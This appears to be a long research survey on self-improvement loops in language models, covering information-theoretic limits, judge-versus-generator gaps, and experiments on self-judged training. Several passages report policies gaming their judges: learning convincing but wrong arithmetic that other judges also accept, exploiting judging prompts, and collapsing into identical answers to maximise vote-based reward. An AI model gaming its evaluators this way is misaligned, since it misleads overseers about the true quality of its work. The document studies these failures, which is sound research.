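Suppose a model has to say whether it rained in a certain village last Tuesday, when rain was as likely as not and nothing in its training data bears on the question. The model can write a thousand reports, debate them, score them and retrain on the winners, and it will still be right half the time. Checking the village's rain gauge would supply one bit of information, and asking a witness who is right 80% of the time would supply 0.28 bits.

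Li and colleagues apply the inequality to self-training. If *Z*ₜ is the model after round *t*, and it alone generates the data that trains the next version, then *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ). With an outside signal *S*, the bound becomes

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ)

where the last term is what the signal reveals about *X* beyond what the model already holds. The first version needs everything in the round to come from the current model and from random numbers unrelated to *X*. Fresh human data, feedback from an environment or a judge independent of the current model would each break that assumption.

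Li and colleagues therefore count a frozen judge as an outside signal. This is too generous when the judge is a frozen copy of the policy's first version. Such a judge can restore information that later versions have lost, but it and the policy derive from the same starting weights, so by the same inequality no later version can hold more information about the world than those weights did. A judge trained on different data can add new information.

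Li and colleagues also report a case from their own unfinished work. A judge model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted of a reply, then decide whether the reply complied. They retrained it repeatedly on its own previous verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each critique looked plausible when read alone. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call it exactly what the inequality predicts. The inequality rules out a gain in information, but it is equally consistent with a judge that stays the same or one that drifts toward accepting everything. Still, taken with the blind-spot table, where acceptance went up, the example shows that a judge without correction can drift in either direction.

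Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They start from the premise that imitation does not by itself favor better models over worse ones, as the ungated loop of Sumit and colleagues illustrated. Producing a better successor therefore requires a criterion for "better" that comes from something other than imitation, and Zenil and colleagues argue that this criterion must not itself reduce to agreement with the model.

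Despite its title, the current revision of the paper by Zenil and colleagues claims less than a general proof that self-improvement is impossible. It corrects two statements as too strong. The first was that each round needs some minimum share of outside data. In their simple mixing model, outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the initial error, even though they shrink toward zero, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently. The second was that a built-in preference for short explanations escapes the data processing inequality. It doesn't, and Zenil and colleagues now treat the inequality as a ceiling that "does not choose an empirical method".

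Their experiment used 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits. A program saw the first eight bits of a string, picked a rule that fitted them, and then received one more bit of evidence in each of 14 cycles. In the closed version, the program's chosen rule supplied each new bit, and accuracy on the next 64 bits ended at 53.8%, about where it began. Accuracy reached 99.0% when the program received true bits from random positions, and 100% when the true bits came from the positions where the candidate rules disagreed most. The lack of improvement in the closed version was almost inevitable, because each new bit matched the rule that produced it and nothing in the loop could reject it. In all three versions, the chosen rules perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so an observer couldn't use that fit to tell which versions were working.

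*Model collapse* can happen when a model learns to imitate finite samples. Rare outputs go missing by chance, and a successor that copies the sample can't bring them back. In the simplest case, where each version copies the frequencies in *N* samples from the last, Zenil and colleagues show that the chance of two random outputs differing falls by a fraction 1/*N* per round on average. With 100 samples, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds. Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, derives a similar loss for a wider class of models and proves that mixing in a varied outside source keeps diversity above a minimum level. Repeatedly training a small language model on its own text sharply raised its error on real text, and replacing a tenth of each batch with outside data prevented this. These results concern unfiltered retraining, though critics sometimes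 cite them against loops that have a gate. In the digit experiment of Yi and colleagues, unfiltered retraining ruined the images, while filtered retraining improved them. Filtering can also reduce variety, because a judge may keep rejecting the kinds of output that are hardest for the policy to produce, as the judge in the digit experiment did. A gate can therefore prevent collapse and still leave the policy with too narrow a range of outputs.

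Accuracy can rise for a time in a loop that brings in no new information. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds. One model writes questions, and a second trains to give whichever answer it already gives most often. Accuracy on separate mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and was declining from round 9. Common warning signs, such as the diversity of the text and the variance of the rewards, fluctuated without signalling the decline. A measure of how much each round's text differed from the previous round's was more useful, because it reached zero in round 3, before accuracy peaked. However, it tracks only novelty and would not detect new material that was wrong. The gains in the first four rounds don't violate the inequality, since sharpening can produce them from what the weights already hold.

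### What computation can add

The optimists' reply begins with the fact that the inequality ignores how much computing it takes to extract information. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a coin hidden in one of 16 boxes. The contents of the boxes determine where the coin is, so they carry 4 bits about its position. Someone who has opened only eight boxes has, on average, 2.5 bits. Opening the rest gives that person another 1.5 bits, even though the contents haven't changed. In another of their experiments, the observed evidence stayed fixed at 16 bits of a hidden string while the programs searched larger sets of possible rules. Averaging over every rule that fitted the evidence brought accuracy on later bits to 74.8%, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained only to predict the next bit.

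Finzi, Qiu and colleagues build a theory around this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Their leading example is AlphaZero, whose only inputs are the rules of chess and a training algorithm, both of them short. By the standard measures of information, running the algorithm adds almost nothing to these inputs, since anyone with unlimited computing power could derive the same network from them. Yet the network holds megabytes of usable knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are the wrong ones for a learner with limited computing power.

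They propose to measure what such a learner can extract. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that minimises

(length of *P* in bits) + (average bits needed to encode *X* using *P*)

For the winning program, the first part is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with this much time can use. The second part is what still looks random to that learner. A long string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every string is equally likely") does as well as any other. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has almost none, because its pattern takes only a few bits to state. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains structure that is worth storing and takes some work to find.

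Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation alone can produce such structure. In these automata, each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules, all equally simple to write down, for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Models learned rule 15 almost at once, so there was little in it to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. They kept improving on rule 54 with more computation, and its epiplexity was high. By the standard measures, none of the three rules creates information, so those measures could not have identified rule 54 as the one worth training on.

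This refutes the claim that a closed loop can't teach a model anything, but it doesn't show that a judge-gated loop will teach it anything true. The automaton's rule generated every training example in the experiment, so none was wrong, and AlphaZero had the same advantage. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, whatever the structure is about, and Finzi and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. A consistent style of flawed proof also has structure, and a policy could learn it thoroughly from a judge that always accepts it.

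Which side is right depends on whether the answer follows from what the loop already contains. If it does, the information argument is true but irrelevant. This is the case for games with known rules, mathematics from fixed axioms, whether a program meets a written specification, and consequences of old data that nobody has worked out. The judge can still stop a loop on such questions, because its blind spots and bias do as much damage to a derivation as to anything else. A proof checker removes that problem, but only for formal proofs.

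The critics are right when the answer depends on information the loop has never had access to, such as the side effects of a new drug, the result of a measurement nobody has taken, or what a particular group of people now wants. A better judge built from the same evidence can make better guesses about these things, but that evidence still limits how accurate the guesses can be.

Zenil and colleagues describe two mechanisms that fit every observation so far and make different predictions only when someone intervenes. A closed loop could discover both, and could even design the experiment to distinguish them, but it would still need someone, or some instrument, to run the experiment and report the result.

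## Whether judging stays easier than producing as models improve

A closed loop can keep improving only while its judge can tell the model's better current answers from its worse ones. The optimists' first premise is that judging which answer is better takes less ability than producing it. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how far this premise, which holds for problems like factoring, extends to ordinary work.

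### The dispute over evaluation and generation

Leike (2022) argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he worked at OpenAI, that judging work is generally easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though much of that agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Even so, a weak judgment can drive selection if it takes about 1% as much time as the work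 being judged.

Leike lists exceptions, where judging is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than checking whether a squiggle is yours, and anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but telling whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it. He also warns that work designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate. In a discussion of his earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader's central objection was that a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer.

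Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, also holds that checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field of research and development. Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that close study of almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, would reveal defects he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice the defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Some readers objected that this shows only that judging is hard, not that it is harder than producing, since someone who can't build a chair can still tell whether it is comfortable. Wentworth answered that a single property that is essential and hard to check is enough to make delegation fail, and gave strategic deception by an AI system as an example.

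The two positions are compatible when a judge selects the loop's improvements. The loop can improve any quality the judge detects, even imperfectly, and the premise requires only that. Qualities the judge misses improve only if they happen to accompany the ones it detects.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth takes this as a counterexample to the principle that judging is easier than producing. Christiano replies that a client who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. A gate can follow the same rule, and rejecting too much often does little harm, as with the strict reward model in the first table. But the gate then also discards good work that the judge can't recognize, much as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine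 makes only those changes it can prove are improvements.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the premise into something measurable. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of a policy *f*'s answers. A judge *g* scores each answer *y* to a question *x*, and a rule *w* converts the score into a weight. For a simple gate, the weight is 1 if the gate keeps the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Filtering changes the policy's distribution of answers to

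*f*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(score of *y*)

and the generation-verification gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*)

In an example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a word problem five times and is right three times. Acting as judge, it accepts three of the answers, two of them correct. Accuracy rises from 60% for all the answers to 66.7% for the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 17%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and take the average.

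The researchers drew 128 answers to each question, judged each answer once, and compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of the full set. The judging methods included the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. The models were pretrained without further tuning, and none was newer than 2024.

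The table shows the gap, in percentage points, on school mathematics problems for Qwen-2 models of four sizes, using the first method. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the diagonal shows each model judging itself.

| Policy | Judge: 0.5 | Judge: 1.5 | Judge: 7 | Judge: 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
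| 72 | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The largest judge raises the smallest policy's score by 24.9 points but its own by only 2.4, and the two smallest judges make the largest policy worse.

Song and colleagues also found that the relative gap grows steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, at least when the judge reasons before scoring. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Optimists could take this to mean that judging pulls further ahead as models grow, but the measure would rise anyway. If *p* is the policy's accuracy on a question and *r* is the judge's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate, the filtering rule gives

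relative gap = *p*(*r* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

The relative gap increases with *p* even if the judge never changes. In the worked example, where *r* stays at 4.5, the relative gap rises from 51% to 70% to 76% over three rounds, while the absolute gap falls from 36 points to 24 and then 8. The relative gap can therefore grow whether judging has improved, stayed the same or become somewhat less reliable on the answers the model now gives.

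On some tasks, filtering made almost no difference. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but filtering changed the accuracy of every model in the family by less than one point. On small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from judging their own solutions, even though checking a completed grid is in general much easier than solving one. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to apply the rules, which would explain why the gap between judging and producing appeared only in more capable models on this task.

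When Qwen-1.5 models repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The models became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, a sign that they had lost some rare correct answers. Part of the first round's improvement came from the smaller models learning the required answer format rather than from judging.

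A gap can close without any decline in the judge. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for a judge that chooses between two answers. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain is

(*q* ÷ 2) × (2*a* − 1)

where *q* is the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is adequate and *a* is how often the judge picks that answer. Suppose *a* is 80%. If the policy is right half the time on every question, *q* is 0.5 and the gain is 15 points. At 95% accuracy, *q* is 0.095 and the gain is less than 3 points. Once both answers are always right or always wrong together, no judge can help.

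### The self-verification cliff

Early tests gave little evidence that models could choose well among their own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared a model's choice among its own answers with a random choice from the same answers, and found no statistically significant advantage for the model's choice in 54 of 56 tests. This doesn't rule out an advantage, and the choices of the strongest models they tried, including GPT-4-turbo, scored slightly higher than random ones on nearly every task.

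Later models do better. Lee and Liang's round of self-verified training also raised Qwen3-4B's score on graduate-level science questions by 9.6 points. But later models still fail to recognize many of their own correct answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) gave models 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

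Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the model's "sampling headroom". If that headroom starts from the accuracy of a single attempt, a single attempt was right about 34.7% of the time. Out of 86 problems, that makes about 30 with one attempt, 36 with the model's own choice and 47 with a perfect choice. The same results therefore contain a positive gap of about 7 points and a shortfall of about 13:

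- gap = accuracy of the chosen answer − accuracy of a typical answer
- shortfall = accuracy of the best available answer − accuracy of the chosen answer

The gap and the shortfall add up to the headroom, so both can grow at once. Suppose a stronger model is right 40% of the time on one attempt and has a correct solution among eight attempts for 68% of problems, which leaves 28 points of headroom. If its judge recovers 36% of that headroom, the same share as before, the model chooses correctly about 50% of the time. The gap has then grown to 10 points and the shortfall to 18.

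The shortfall measures how much a better judge would add in the current round. The gap drives improvement, and a loop stops when the gap reaches zero, whatever the size of the shortfall. Jain therefore goes too far in calling the shortfall "a structural ceiling on same-model self-improvement".

The finding that the shortfall widens with ability is also tentative, because it comes from comparing two models from different companies. A more capable judge from another model family added 3.5 points (three problems out of 86), and a less capable one subtracted 2.3 (two problems). The Qwen-2 table shows larger effects that support the same conclusion about outside judges, although those models are much older.

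A shortfall can also shrink with better methods of judging. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the policy produced a correct candidate for 88 of 200 tasks that had a free and exact checker. A naive selection rule picked a correct candidate on 67 of those 88 tasks and a trained critic did so on 85, so further gains depended almost entirely on the policy producing new correct answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) found that models selected better by comparing their own solutions in pairs than by majority vote on harder and more varied tasks. On AIME problems, where accuracy was already high, voting remained competitive.

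### Where improvement stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how the gap closes during training. *U*ₛ measures the policy's uncertainty about its own answers, and *U*ᵥ measures its uncertainty about the answers that it selects from several attempts. Lower values stand for greater ability. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

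d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*

*E* ≈ *k*(*U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ) − *b*

Here α is the rate at which the policy improves, β is the corresponding rate for the judge, and *k* and *b* are constants that the researchers estimate. If α is larger than β, the policy catches up with the judge and the gap shrinks exponentially to *b*/*k*, which need not be zero. The policy's uncertainty ends at

*U*ₛ(final) = *U*ₛ(start) − (starting gap − *b*/*k*) ÷ (1 − β/α)

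Suppose *b* is zero and the starting gap is 4 units. If the judge never improves, the policy gains 4 units and stops. If the judge improves half as fast as the policy, the policy gains 8 units, and at three quarters of the policy's rate it gains 16. If they improve equally fast, the gap never closes and these equations set no limit. Much of the disagreement between optimists and critics is about the ratio β/α. Sun and colleagues assume that it is less than 1, which guarantees a limit in their model.

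Oddly, the equations also predict that, for a given starting level of the judge, a policy that starts out worse ends up better, because the larger initial gap between them makes the judge improve more.

In experiments on small Phi and Llama models, exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainties measured over ten rounds of training. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 30% to 45%, but it was tested on the same problems it trained on. The fits are good evidence that improvement levels off but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, since many processes that level off would produce similar curves. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of judging ability, because *U*ᵥ can fall when training makes the selected answers more probable, whether or not the model has become better at selecting them.

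*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tests more directly how much judging improves along with answering. Training models to produce better answers did not make them correspondingly better at judging their own answers, even on the same task. This counts against the optimists' second premise and suggests a low β/α in Sun and colleagues' terms. But models trained only to verify answered about as well as models trained to answer, and sometimes better. Optimists can therefore keep the idea of mutual improvement, but they have to train the judge too instead of expecting it to improve on its own.

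### Recognising facts

Judging can be easier than producing even on factual questions, which should be the worst case because a model that doesn't know an answer seems to have no way of checking it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested recall and recognition as training went on. Recognition developed first, so for a time a model could confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one without being able to name the cure. Recognition also survived better than recall when the models went on to train on unrelated facts.

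GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024, including stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. On the most obscure facts, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. On facts with somewhat more coverage, they could recognise answers they couldn't recall, and on the best-covered facts they could do both. More training data can therefore open a gap between recognising and recalling answers, then close it.

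This can be reconciled with the trivia result of Song and colleagues because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas a policy in a closed loop has to produce its own. If the policy never produces the right cure, being able to recognise the name doesn't help. It also already rates its own wrong answers as plausible, which makes them harder to reject than many of the errors an outsider might suggest.

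In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to an old question. The models gave the new answer but still accepted both. The new training data contained nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong. A model like this, used as a judge, would accept outdated answers as correct.

### What makes an answer easy to judge

Judging is clearly easier than producing when a correct answer comes with a short certificate, meaning something that proves the answer correct and takes little work to check. A completed Sudoku grid is its own certificate. Such certificates stay the same as models improve, and better models find them easier to check, as the largest models did with Sudoku.

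Longer work can remain easy to judge if it breaks into parts that the judge can check separately. Suppose a judge catches 90% of faulty steps in a proof and wrongly objects to one sound step in 1,000, with independent errors. It is then about 10 times as likely to pass a correct proof as one with a single faulty step, whether the proofs have ten steps or a thousand. But it passes 99% of correct ten-step proofs and only 37% of correct thousand-step proofs. Wentworth describes a case where this kind of checking doesn't work. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test in advance, and when it fails, finding the faulty part is itself a large project.

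Judging is also easier when the output can be run quickly. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while checking whether the site works takes very little time. But a site that works for its visitors can still have a security hole. Wentworth doubts that he could confirm that a contractor's code has none, and writing a formal specification of what he wants might take as much work as writing the code. Christiano's answer is to use AI systems to find the holes, because a claim that a specific hole exists is usually easy to check. Checking that no holes remain is harder, and will become harder still if a policy makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

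A judge loses much of its advantage in unfamiliar work, where it doesn't know which mistakes are common or what to look at first. Deciding what matters may be most of the problem there, so judging requires much of the expertise that producing does. Delayed effects are another obstacle, because a more capable judge can predict them better but can't observe them any sooner. Some answers also depend on facts the judge doesn't have. Wentworth gives the example of a biology paper about what controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data, but can't reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is true.

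In a talk on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith argues that some parts of that research are much easier to evaluate than others. A self-improvement loop working across such a field would improve fastest on the parts that are easy to judge, and its average score could keep rising for some time after it had stopped improving on the rest.

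## Whether training finds and enlarges the judge's mistakes

A fixed judge misses more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's, but comparing finished models doesn't show whether training on a judge's verdicts makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tracked a policy through training without training the judge to judge better. Training should mostly average out the judge's errors if they are random, but if training steers the policy toward answers the judge overrates, the judge's scores will rise while the policy's accuracy won't.

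### A check against hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each iteration, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge saw the question and one answer, with no reference solution, and scored the answer from 0 to 1. Training taught the policy to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. To measure real progress, Zhou checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 separate problems against the correct answers, and kept the results out of both the judge's prompt and the training. Zhou also required a terse answer format and switched off the policy's usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

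During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The gap between them was already 51 points before training and grew to 74. Because the policy and the judge were the same model, training might just have made the judge more lenient. Zhou rescored a sample of answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, and its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The answers themselves had become more convincing. They were tidy and slightly shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

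At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. A policy that reproduced the accepted answers would, by the filtering rule, have gone from 21% correct to 28%. The trained policy gained no accuracy and learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted 91% of the time. In a control run, Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the overestimate to grow in the original run. The small gain in accuracy means that even perfect feedback taught the policy little in a run this short.

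The policy trained only against its own verdicts, yet its new mistakes fooled other judges too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepts an answer only if all three members do. It accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs, and 65% on average. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% in that most favourable run, where it did barely better than Llama alone. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't help, as the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

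Training doesn't always find the judge's mistakes. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, but it didn't rise in the other two.

### How far the score can move from the truth

With *p* for the policy's accuracy, as in the filtering rule, subtracting *p* from the share of answers the judge accepts gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (false-positive rate) − *p* × (1 − true-positive rate)

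The score cannot exceed 1, so it can exceed the true accuracy, *p*, by at most 1 − *p*, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou's policy was right 21% of the time, which limits the gap to 79 points, and the actual gap was within 6 points of that limit.

When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. In one of these tests, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer wrong answers to accept, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the judge had improved.

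High accuracy therefore protects a loop only while it stays on questions the policy mostly gets right. To keep improving, a loop has to move on to harder questions, where accuracy falls and scores can be inflated more. How inflated they become depends on the judge. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time, so its score could have exceeded its accuracy by up to 36 points, but before any training the gap was only 9 points.

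### Making the judge answer first

Zhou reduced the judge's errors by requiring it to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly, to 3.5%. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring was much less effective, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Seeing a finished solution seems to make a judge more likely to agree with it, and committing to an answer first removes most of that effect.

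A judge that commits independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This gives a second bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's own accuracy on those questions)

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the school problems on its own, so the bound is about 0.07. When the training reward came from the judge's independent answers, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in Zhou's checks. The policy's accuracy stayed flat here too.

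In a closed loop, the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong matters a great deal. In this experiment, the model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and about 20% as a policy, because Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning. With that reasoning on, the two would tend to fail on the same questions, and the judge's average accuracy would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong.

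The remedy also means that the optimists can no longer rely on their first premise, that recognising a good answer takes less ability than producing one. Suppose a commit-first judge, which accepts only answers that match its own, solves 40% of a set of hard problems. On the other 60%, it rejects every correct answer and may accept a wrong answer that repeats its own mistake. It therefore can't recognise a solution it couldn't have found, though it could still stay ahead of the policy by using more computation on each problem, as AlphaZero's search did.

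Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each programming problem and let a judge pick among them, with no training. Picking from all 16 instead of taking one at random widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 percentage points to 59. The number of chosen programs that worked barely changed. Having the judge commit to its own program first narrowed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

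Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same split with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them under the recommended settings of a widely used evaluation package. The loop kept the two best-scoring solutions from each batch of eight as seeds for the next. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. The judge had praised the faulty line. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero. On a task about parsing durations, where the judge's own solution was wrong, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One of those runs ended with solutions that scored 0.99 but passed two thirds of the hidden checks, the same fraction as the judge's own solution.

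The study is small, with only two runs per task. Opus 4.8 also solved the interval task in only one of three separate attempts, so the success there may be partly luck. The much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and when it judged under the ordinary settings, only 4 of 96 candidates scored well but failed the hidden tests. A judge's general strength is evidently a poor guide to its reliability on a particular task. Gozel tested that reliability by having the judge attempt the task and checking the result. This cost pennies, but the check requires an outside anchor.

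### Where self-judging has worked

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called RLSR, in which a fixed copy of the policy supplies the reward. The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers tried four judging prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B, and the policy learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, which they had developed to reduce false positives, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic. Training with this prompt used no outside check, but the researchers relied on the checking program to see which prompts resisted exploitation and so which judge to use.

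On a set of simple integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were each about 10%. The model still improved with training, although the false-positive rate gradually rose. When the model also wrote its own practice questions, it reached 43% on problems from an MIT integration contest, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They suspect that the frozen judge set the limit.

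In their most encouraging result, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the contest, judged a policy that started at 50%. The policy reached 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. Under the commit-first rule, a judge that solves 42% of such problems would have rejected correct answers to most of them.

These tasks are unusually easy to judge, though. Anyone can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it. The school problems in Zhou's experiment can't be checked this way, because a final number alone doesn't show whether it is right. The judge in that experiment also accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start, compared with about 10% for the simple integrals.

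Self-judging has also done well on open-ended work. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. A frozen copy of the starting policy judged whether each answer met a list of criteria, and the method then used the judge's gradients to identify which words had contributed to the reward. The table shows scores for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

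| Judge used in training | HealthBench (medical advice) | ResearchQA (academic questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Copy of the policy | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 55.4 |

A judge with 20 times as many parameters added only 1.4 points on medical advice and 0.4 on academic questions. But the criteria came with the datasets, so the judge only had to check whether an answer met them, for example by mentioning a particular risk, and didn't have to decide what a good answer should contain. Another language model graded the final test, and it could share the training judge's blind spots. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that grader with one from a different company, the self-judged gain on HealthBench fell from 12.3 points to 8.3. The experiment couldn't show whether the advice was medically correct, so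 it can't rule out the inflation that hidden answers exposed in Zhou's experiment.

### Voting as the judge

A loop can use a vote instead of judging prompts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded every answer that agreed with the most common one. At its best, the method roughly doubled the starting accuracy on separate tests. On two of three training sets, it matched training with the correct answers.

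On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, as the model learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers always agree with one another, so this earned the maximum reward. Accuracy collapsed in the same way on an easier set after more than two passes through the data.

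Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training early, but choosing when to stop required correct answers to 1% of the problems. The second was to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial agreement. This needed no correct answers, and the model kept improving through three passes. The third was to take the votes once, from the original model, and use them as fixed labels. A model that gives the same answer to every problem then gets little reward, because the labels don't shift to match it, but they also can't improve as the model does.

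*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar declines in three Qwen models. Also training on rephrased versions of each question prevented the declines. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, help as long as higher confidence tends to mean a correct answer. But every such method the paper tested eventually collapsed, whatever its settings.

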